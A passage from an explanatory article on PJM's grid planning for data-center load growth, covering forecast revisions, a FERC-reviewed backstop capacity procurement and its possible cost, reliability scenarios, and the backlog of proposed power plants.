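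The 30 GW is still a forecast, and part of the shortage may also exist only in forecasts. In July, PJM asked FERC to let it buy the missing 6,831 MW separately, with contracts of up to 15 years. FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, 2026). By November, utilities had lowered their forecasts for large customers, and analysts at Jefferies thought PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW (Howland, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, 2026).

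At PJM's original price limit of $555 per megawatt per day, 6,831 MW would cost almost $1.4 billion a year, and 630 MW about $128 million. Better forecasts could therefore save customers a lot of money. But 630 MW is the low end of the estimate, and the purchase was not meant to cover all of the growth expected by 2030. Utilities may also have become more careful because PJM planned to bill the companies that serve the load. That would be a useful check because it gives utilities a reason to doubt their own customers' requests.

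PJM warns in its five-year strategy that strain on the grid could increase through 2031 even in a weak AI market, because so many data centers are already under construction. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a study for Pennsylvania's utility commission. In the study's worst case, which is not its forecast, power shortages would occur on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times PJM's planning standard.

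Developers have proposed plenty of power plants. In August, PJM accepted 715 projects for study, totaling 201.5 GW, after checking their deposits and land rights. Another 51 GW already had signed connection agreements, but PJM said many of those projects weren't being built or had slowed because of permits and equipment shortages. Planners therefore have to guess which power plants will be built as well as which data centers.

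*In PJM, power developers are ready to build* (Glen Thomas, 2026) gives another explanation on behalf of the region's power producers. Thomas wrote that more than 55 GW of generation had cleared PJM's review but needed transmission lines and contracts with data centers. The producers he represents would profit from those contracts, but lenders do want to know who will buy a plant's power. A data center with a site, a tenant and good credit can sign such a contract, unlike a landowner still hoping to find a tenant.
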